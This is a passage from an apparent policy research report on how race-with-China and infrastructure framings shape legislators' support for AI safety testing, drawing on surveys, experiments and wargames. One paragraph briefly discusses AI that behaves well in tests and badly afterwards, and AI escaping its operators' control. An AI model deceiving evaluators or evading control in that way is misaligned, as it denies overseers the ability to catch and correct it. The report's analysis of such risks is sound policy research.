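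Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed AI laws, and also if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. The greater interest among legislators new to AI policy suggests that the race frame might have had the most influence early on, before they had heard other descriptions of AI. There must be few of these newcomers left by now.

### Whether Congress follows the public

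*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines what leads members of Congress to discuss AI on their own initiative. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress, and also counted New York Times articles. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition. His competition frame covers both economic and military rivalry with China, so it combines what this report calls the race and arms-race frames. A tweet could contain more than one frame.

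Two series that both grow over three years will look related even if neither affects the other, so Schiff used a time-series model (ARIMA) that allows for trends and for the similarity between consecutive weeks. It estimates how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when the public's tweet count was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a count varies) higher than usual.

| Subject of the tweets | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase | p-value |
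|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics or competition.

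These figures can't show whether Congress or the public moved first, because they compare tweets from the same week. When Schiff reversed the analysis to test whether Congress influenced the public, the p-value for all AI tweets was almost the same (0.002), but the increase was only 2.4 percent. Much of the difference between the percentage increases could arise because a count of six or seven tweets a week varies more, in percentage terms, than a count of 31,000.

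His other model, a vector autoregression, is better evidence. It predicts how much Congress, the public and the newspaper each discuss AI from what all three did in the previous two weeks. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Still, an outside event such as a product launch could have produced this pattern by reaching the public first and Congress a week later.

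The claim that the public had influence only on economics is weaker. A rough calculation from the p-values gives a margin of error of about 24 points for the 7-point gap between innovation (20 percent) and ethics (13 percent). Even the gap between innovation and competition could be due to chance, because members of Congress averaged less than one tweet a week about competition. "The public" here means people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom were probably enthusiasts or worked in technology.

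The trends within Congress may matter more for safety arguments. Over the three years, the share of its AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the share about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. So members talked more about harms even as they talked more about China. Attention in Congress does not seem to have worked as it did for the invented senator in the earlier example, for whom caring more about one consideration meant caring less about others. However, Schiff's ethics frame included bias and human rights as well as safety, and a member can tweet about a harm without wanting a law against it.

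### Why some AI bills divide the parties

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states did so. Because the response rate was only about 2 percent, the respondents were probably legislators who were already interested in AI. Republicans were also somewhat overrepresented.

Seventy-three percent of the legislators surveyed said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy enough to address. Only 45 percent would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although this was the second most popular law on the list, after one on privacy. Part of the gap may exist because the first question made legislators choose between two views. Still, many of them were evidently concerned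 about the risks but did not support a fairly mild measure against them.

The parties also differed more about measures than about risks. Democrats and Republicans expressed similar concern (76 and 70 percent), but 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. The survey included only about 43 Democrats, so the margin of error on such gaps is roughly 16 to 18 points. The difference over regulation is therefore probably real, but the similarity in concern is less certain.

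Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the issue falls into. A subsystem is the established network of committees, agencies and interest groups that handles a subject such as insurance or policing. The researchers then studied four cases of AI regulation that became law, one of which involved two votes in Illinois.

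| Law | What it required | What the debate was about | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents about software that scores defendants before trial | Transparency, after sponsors dropped a rule on bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review interview videos | Applicants' privacy | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from some employers that use AI | Bias and the burden on business | Some Republicans opposed |
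| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports by insurers on their use of AI | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause in purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Several harms, including bias and privacy | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the sponsors first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that such bias was speculative or did not exist. The sponsors then argued that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". They removed the requirement that developers show that their tools were free from bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Shifting the focus from bias to transparency made agreement easier but weakened the bill.

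The bill had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. These companies lose business when software leads judges to release more defendants without bail. Companies threatened by AI may therefore want rules that AI developers oppose, and they often have more experienced lobbyists than the developers do. In Colorado's insurance debate, by contrast, the companies using AI opposed regulation, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and every vote followed party lines. No academics testified in that debate, but a year later six supported the facial recognition bill, which only two witnesses opposed.

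Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attempts to attach a new issue to whichever existing subject offers the best chance of success. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered both schools and police, which made it harder to treat as another argument about policing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill may benefit in a similar way because it assigns testing to the Department of Energy, which also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. A senator could therefore see the bill as a matter of national security instead of consumer regulation.

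But describing AI in military terms could divide legislators too. In the survey, 65 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. An arms-race frame might therefore win over Republicans who dislike business regulation while making Democrats suspicious of what the government would do with the models it tests.

None of the four cases concerned China or the loss of control over AI. All the bills passed, so the cases can't show which arguments defeat a bill. Roll-call votes offer a broader record. Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* features the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who identified 181 state AI bills up to 2022 and studied how individual legislators voted on them. Jacobson and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and co-authors that found party and ideology playing a growing role. The votes, like the survey,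 came before most legislators had used ChatGPT.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected city, county and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

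Here belief and support both rose, by far more than in any of the framing experiments. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but ChatGPT seems the most likely one. If so, seeing what a technology can do may change officials' views more than hearing a new description of it. The parties again held similar views of most risks and benefits but disagreed about policies, which suggests that a Republican official who opposes a safety rule is often already convinced that AI is risky.

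### Whether politicians respond like voters

Most framing experiments use ordinary citizens, so it matters whether politicians respond the same way. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on both the public and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups responded significantly differently to only 19 of 162 treatments, or 12 percent, after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Their views on foreign policy were also more similar once he adjusted for demographic differences.

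*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) weakens the first result. It removed unsuitable treatments, such as placebos, and combined similar ones, which raised the share with significant differences between elites and the public to 23 percent. More importantly, only 28 treatments had clearly changed the public's answers and only 30 had clearly changed the elites'. A treatment that changes nobody's mind has the same effect on both groups, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to one that worked.

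Effects on elites and the public differed significantly for 43 percent of the 28 treatments that affected the public and 63 percent of the 30 that affected elites. These percentages are probably too high, because treatments selected for a large effect in one group include some whose effect looked large by chance. But they are a good reason not to assume that a text about an AI race would move senators by the same few points as it moves online survey respondents.

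Politicians might differ from voters partly because they know more. *The Expertise Paradox* reports that making politicians feel like experts increased their self-confidence, and suggests that specialists may be less willing to follow public opinion in their own field. A senator who has worked on AI for years might therefore ignore a poll showing public support for testing. However, many politicians do not feel like experts on AI. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52 percent of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

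Strong prior views can also keep politicians from accepting evidence. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested this in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. They expected politicians to reject evidence against their views, but thought more evidence would overcome the resistance. According to Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, the politicians did reject such evidence, and more of it made them hold to their views more firmly. Voters responded in roughly the same way. But politicians without strong prior views interpreted the information well.

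This resistance is called motivated reasoning, and it could affect both sides of the AI debate. A senator who has campaigned on beating China may dismiss an accident report as planted by a competitor, and one who has campaigned for a pause may dismiss evidence that testing is enough. The Danish results suggest that advocates for or against safety rules should reach legislators before those legislators take a public position.

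Evidence can change what legislators do. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators received research about pending proposals. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* says that Zelizer's briefings made legislators, and colleagues who shared their offices, more likely to co-sponsor the bills. Co-sponsorship is a public act of support, so it is much more informative than a click, but it is still easier than voting for a bill that the party's leaders oppose.

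The Niskanen Center also discusses Christian Fong's study of legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. The colleagues they usually worked with began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills. If the same is true of AI bills, a speech about the race with China might need to persuade only a few committee members, whose colleagues would then follow. Many votes for or against a safety bill may then reveal little about what each legislator believes.

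Party leaders and lobbyists can influence legislators more directly than they can influence voters. A leader can offer a committee seat, and a lobbyist can supply a draft amendment along with the argument for it. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

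Legislators must also consider who will blame them. A senator who votes to require safety tests gets little credit when they work, because nobody sees the accidents they prevent. But if a Chinese company releases a better model while an American one is still in testing, her opponent can point to the release and blame the tests, even if the Chinese company would have been ahead without them. A senator could therefore vote against testing even if she believes it would do more good than harm.

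An official may also be wrong about what voters would blame her for. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024 to compare what foreign policy elites thought Americans believed with what Americans said. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. It's hard to say how this mistake would affect AI policy. An official who thinks voters are isolationist might expect them to oppose joint safety rules with China, but she might also expect them not to care much about China's progress.

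A poll reported by Semafor suggests that officials overestimate how much voters care about the AI race with China. AI guardrails had broader bipartisan support than American technological leadership over China, although competition with China is one of the main reasons for national AI policy. The poll's sponsor, a coalition of artists' groups that wants AI companies to respect copyright, had an interest in that result. Nobody seems to have asked members of Congress how many votes they think they would lose by supporting a safety test.

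### What national security officials have told researchers

The American foreign policy community is less united on China than the phrase "Washington consensus" implies. Interviews and a survey found that many members see China as a competitor but disagree about which policies would help the United States compete. Those who leaned Republican or had military experience were more confrontational. Two officials can therefore both see AI as a race with China and still disagree about mandatory testing.

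The most useful evidence on AI itself is a 2026 survey of 111 people with experience in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and military planning, including current and former officials and outside experts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* summarizes the results. Ninety-six percent of respondents agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems.

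More than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", and nobody rated any other risk that highly. So people who work on national security do not necessarily think that agreed limits help the enemy. But the nuclear questions concerned a limit that the United States would give up little by accepting, since few military planners want to hand the decision to AI anyway. A question about delaying a useful military system for three months would have better tested whether safety or speed matters more to respondents.

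Officials have also taken part in RAND wargames about advanced AI, in which players discuss a crisis and recommend what the government should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a simulated committee of the president's top security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and experts, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND's Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios.

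Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, is about the rivalry between countries and companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. People who ran 43 sessions of the game over four years concluded that AI races are destabilizing and that cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But the moderators decide what happens after each move, so these lessons partly reflect what the designers already believed.

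Wargames can reveal options that officials overlook and arguments they find persuasive under pressure, but they show the effect of a frame only if the organisers run the same crisis with different descriptions and randomly assign players to each. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this with officials and a safety measure, or one that gives national security officials different texts about an AI race and then asks them about mandatory testing. Such experiments are possible in principle, since the political scientist Peez recruited 253 staff members from the U.S. executive branch for an experiment on the war in Ukraine and compared them with the public.

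Randomized wargames would need many sessions, because players on one team influence each other and researchers can count only one decision per team. If RAND had used a single scenario for all 52 sessions and mentioned a Chinese rival in half of them, it could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall from 70 to 30 percent in the share of teams that recommended a safety test. A survey of state legislators with a 2 percent response rate would do little better, with about 65 people in each of two groups.

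A briefing experiment like Zelizer's is more promising. Researchers could give every legislator in several states the same facts about a testing bill, present them to a random half as part of a race with China, and record who co-sponsors the bill. They could also ask each legislator before and after the briefing how likely a serious AI accident is. If legislators in the race group co-sponsored the bill less often than the others but did not come to see an accident as less likely, that would be good evidence that the race frame can weaken support for a safety measure without making the danger seem less likely.

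## AI described as infrastructure

An experiment on speeches about the race with China needs a different description of AI for comparison, and infrastructure is an obvious candidate. But people who call AI infrastructure can mean different things. An economist may mean a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity. A hospital manager may mean a component of a system that has to work every day. A county official may mean data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and the power lines that supply them. The infrastructure frame is about other activities depending on AI, so the official's meaning fits it only loosely.

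| What the listener pictures | Safety argument we would expect to gain | Measures it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity spreading through the economy | Society has to prepare for harm it can't fully predict | Early warning, stronger defences for schools and hospitals |
| A component of a hospital, bank or power grid | A failure hurts everyone who relies on the service | Testing for each use, incident reporting |
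| Data centres and power lines | Neighbours bear costs so that others can use AI | Limits on electricity and water use, refusal of permits |

The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill does not clearly fit in this table. It resembles component inspection, but the government would test a general model before anyone knew which hospitals or banks would use it.

### The comparison with electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged them around production lines, and productivity figures showed little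 benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most harm, like most benefit, comes from using AI rather than developing it. If so, society would have time to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related argument and points out that such adaptation usually takes deliberate effort, as with the speed limits that helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

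One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely mainly on email filters and safer browsers. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many services would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses.

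These views are close to what we predicted from the content of the infrastructure frame. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about discrimination, job losses and inequality than about catastrophes. They treat the theft of a model as a shock that society should be able to absorb, and call catastrophic loss of control the most speculative risk they discuss. But they reached these conclusions through a long argument, so we can't infer from the match how a senator would respond to hearing that AI is like electricity.

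The comparison also affects which measures seem excessive. Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor took him to favour extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. These criteria resemble securitization theory's account of exceptional measures.

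The testing bill partly meets the first two criteria but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it in the ordinary way. The stricter bills of December 2026, which would let the government block a model, are much harder to reconcile with the idea of AI as a normal technology.

Comparing AI to electricity may persuade officials to accept arguments for resilience that are unusually hard to turn into policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI-assisted hackers will put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, but admit that governments have invested too little in protecting them. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies.

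### Failures in hospitals and banks

Reliability is easier to explain to someone with no opinion about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Part of the problem was that its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet.

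A failure like this is a reason to test a product where people will use it and to require hospitals to report what goes wrong. Such reports can also lead to rules. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, was followed by new curbs on trading, including automatic pauses.

Some AI harms are harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can often link a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect people and regulators have been slow to act. We should therefore expect arguments about reliability to be most credible when a failure is visible and has an identifiable cause. The Epic tool's failure meets both conditions, but the harm from software that makes thousands of hiring decisions slightly worse may meet neither.

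Narayanan and Kapoor also use the comparison with infrastructure to argue that countries have little reason to compete by cutting safety. They say accidents mainly hurt the country that allows them, which is why there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but no equivalent in nuclear power. This argument is persuasive for a sepsis tool, but less so for an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers, as some did in 2026, because the victims may be far from the company that ran the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor treat cyberattacks separately, as misuse, but that category doesn't cover an agent that attacks without anyone's instruction.

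### Winning by spreading AI

Describing AI as infrastructure can change what it means for a country to win the AI competition, though countries still compete. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, which he calls diffusion, than from inventing it. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that his book on the subject drew attention from Microsoft and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister.

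Ding (2023) presented the argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He had sorted the indicators in a 2020 international index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He said claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

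In the expectancy-value model, Ding is trying to change a belief rather than a weight. After the race speech, the invented senator's total was −2.0. If Ding convinces her that a 60-day delay hardly matters when adoption takes decades, and she raises the delay's value from −5 to −1, her total becomes +0.4. She then supports the test, though she still cares most about the race. Any value above about −1.7 would make her total positive.

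Some of Ding's evidence is out of date. He said in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by years, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that adversaries can match the most advanced American abilities within months. The argument from diffusion doesn't need a large American lead, however. Ding himself stated a more lasting limit, which is that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and that being first may matter more for military power. His testimony is therefore a much better reply to the race frame than to the arms-race frame.

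The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative also emphasises diffusion. It mainly aims to get industries to use AI, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. Transformer calls the initiative China's most comprehensive national AI strategy and reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

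This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese policy is mainly a race to AGI, but it doesn't rule out such a race later. China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it. A plan to spread AI also doesn't show that China would accept limits on its most powerful models.

American officials have more openly linked AI infrastructure to the race with China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it proposes cutting regulation and speeding up AI infrastructure projects. David Sacks described victory as a situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, a county that spends six months considering a data centre uses up part of the lead,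 as the three-month test did in the first senator's speech.

The plan's language may also have weakened safety arguments in China. New America researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan was released. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is a secondhand remark from one person, but it suggests how a race frame in one country could affect the credibility of safety arguments in another.

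A contest over AI adoption has no clear end point. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age people in China. China still had about 2.6 times as many users. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan as saying that China is "running a different kind of race".

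The mixture of frames can also help safety arguments. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. A senator who wants to beat China could accept this argument without caring less about that goal, as long as she thinks winning will take years.

### Loss of control and sudden gains in ability

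The usual objection to the electricity comparison is that it leads people to overlook how AI differs from electricity, such as in its ability to help with AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* centres its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on this difference. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes far more capable than people.

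The group expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. It argues that slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence about AI companies, which face little regulation and use their own newest models immediately. AI's abilities could therefore increase enormously before most of the economy had changed. Individuals elsewhere may also adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

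The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary safeguards would contain an AI that acted against its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer for systems that misbehave openly, but a system that behaved well during tests and badly afterwards would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings. The AI Futures Project accepts that such safeguards can work while AI is near human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI.

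Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero but further research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as speculative. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on too many unproven assumptions. The reply seems right on this point, because not knowing whether a risk is real is a reason to investigate it and take modest precautions, not to act as if it were zero.

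But Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask governments to ignore loss of control. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid gains in ability would be dangerous if a company kept them secret. Both sides supported independent audits and more transparency, and accepted that the normal-technology view would have failed if AI as capable as the best people at nearly everything arrived within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated that the view holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

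A senator who hears only that AI is like electricity won't hear these conditions. Narayanan complained that people assume they know what "normal" means, and a legal scholar writing for Jotwell predicted that the phrase would invite misinterpretation. A speaker can avoid the problem by stating the risk directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) calls AI a general-purpose technology and also warns that some future systems may be uncontrollable. Whether the infrastructure frame weakens arguments about loss of control probably depends on whether the speaker explains what would make the comparison fail.

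### Data centres and public opinion

Data centres let opponents of AI act locally. A county board may be able to deny a building permit, even though it can't order a company to test a model. Opponents can also argue that a data centre will raise its neighbours' electricity bills, use water and make noise, and people can accept that argument without believing a forecast about superintelligence.

Supporters of the AI race also have an answer to this argument. Transformer reports that the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, blamed Chinese propaganda for a coordinated effort to turn Americans against data centres. A resident who believes this may start to see a neighbour's complaint about noise as helping a rival country.

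The AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres in its June 2026 survey. If a data centre would have no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of respondents wanted to ban it and 21 percent to allow it. If its AI systems had to follow guardrails, support for a ban fell to 38 percent and 47 percent chose to allow it. In a direct choice between the two, 73 percent preferred the data centre with guardrails and 6 percent the one without.

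The guardrails covered AI safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. They did not limit electricity bills, water use or noise. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who first chose the ban dropped it when offered rules that did not address these local problems. Some opposition to data centres may therefore be opposition to unregulated AI. Alternatively, any mention of guardrails may make a project sound more responsible. Pollsters could test this by asking about a data centre with guarantees about bills and water but no rules for its AI.

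Brodeur and colleagues' environmental experiment provides better evidence about cause and effect. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text said that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100.

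| Answer | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI will be good for humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |

The evidence that positive messages lowered support for regulation is weaker than the experiment's summary suggests. The combined effect of −4.2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The effect was significant when the positive text cited a news article (−6.0) but not when it cited a scientific study. The source made little difference to most answers, so this contrast may be due to chance. The negative text's effect on support for regulation was significant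 in the one-sided test (p = 0.027) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

Beliefs changed about five times as much as support for regulation. The 2024 articles on AI's benefits and dangers also changed beliefs much more than support for regulation. The positive text did more to increase support for subsidies, probably because both the text and the subsidy concerned energy use in buildings. Politicians who praise AI's benefits may find it easier to win public money for AI than support for looser rules.

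Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor the AI Policy Institute compared infrastructure wording with race wording, and the experiment asked about environmental rules, not safety tests. Any effect of the infrastructure frame on safety arguments therefore has to be inferred from the frame's content. The most suggestive result, in the last row of the table, is that a text about electricity use made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. A campaign about data centres might therefore make people more receptive to warnings about AI in general, even if it never mentions them.

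## The China race argument against AI safety rules

Legislators who cite China as a reason to reject a safety rule usually rely on three premises: safety rules slow American developers down, Chinese developers will not slow down, and the country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage. They conclude that the rules do the United States more harm than good.

That conclusion also depends on how bad losing the lead would be and how much harm the rules would prevent. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and losing the lead to China would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The rule is then worth having unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than two points. Supporters and critics of the race argument seldom estimate these numbers, but most replies to the argument are about one of them.

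| Step in the argument | Common reply | Difficulty with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules slow American developers | Clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment | A compulsory wait takes time even under a good law |
| China will not slow down | China already regulates AI and does not seem bent on superintelligence | It has not agreed to limit its most powerful models |
| The leader gains a lasting advantage | Rivals catch up within months | A few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself |
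| Losing the lead is worse than the harm that rules prevent | A race could end in war or in AI that nobody controls | American rules do not protect anyone from careless Chinese developers |

### The regulation sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes an extreme form of this argument, which he calls the "regulation sacrifice". It holds that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. People who hold this view expect to win first and then write the rules from a position of strength. Abiri accepts that AI competition matters for national security, but asks whether giving up safety rules would make a country more secure.

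He doubts that any lead would last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its rules may gain only a brief advantage. But a supporter of the race argument can use the same figures, since a small lead is easier to lose. Which reading is better depends on how much it would matter to be a few months behind. A short delay does the United States little harm if the follower can always catch up, but if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the country that is behind at that moment might never catch up.

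Abiri also argues that rules need not slow innovation, and says that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is reasonable evidence that audits and security standards need not slow innovation, since companies can meet them while they keep working, but it is much weaker evidence about a compulsory wait before release.

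His account of China gives both sides evidence on the second premise. In July 2023, Chinese authorities dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI, apparently to help the industry, but they kept security assessments and made companies file their algorithms with the government. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. This evidence suggests that a country can keep some rules and stay competitive, which counts against the first premise, but it doesn't show that China would match an American delay.

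Abiri finally argues that deregulation makes a country less safe. He expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, or that the race might end in war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war. A legislator could accept all three premises and still find these dangers worse than coming second.

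Few politicians fully endorse the regulation sacrifice. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri's objections therefore don't answer the more common position that some rules are fine but a particular one would take too long.

### The case for staying ahead

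The best reason to accept more risk at home is that American rules can't make Chinese AI safer. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the first AI to escape its operators' control may be a Chinese one. Americans would then have given up their lead without getting the safety they wanted.

Advocates also care about what a leader could do with its position. Anthropic argues in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and mainly have to avoid squandering it.

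The military stakes are easy to explain to a defence committee. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and to spread propaganda abroad.

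Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or else face a superior military. Palladium points out that telling a rival this is dangerous, because Chinese leaders who expected permanent subjugation might try to seize Taiwan before it was too late.

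Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would overcome a rival's strengths in manufacturing, energy and logistics. These are good questions because a "lead" could range from a higher test score to an unbeatable military, and only the second would justify a large sacrifice.

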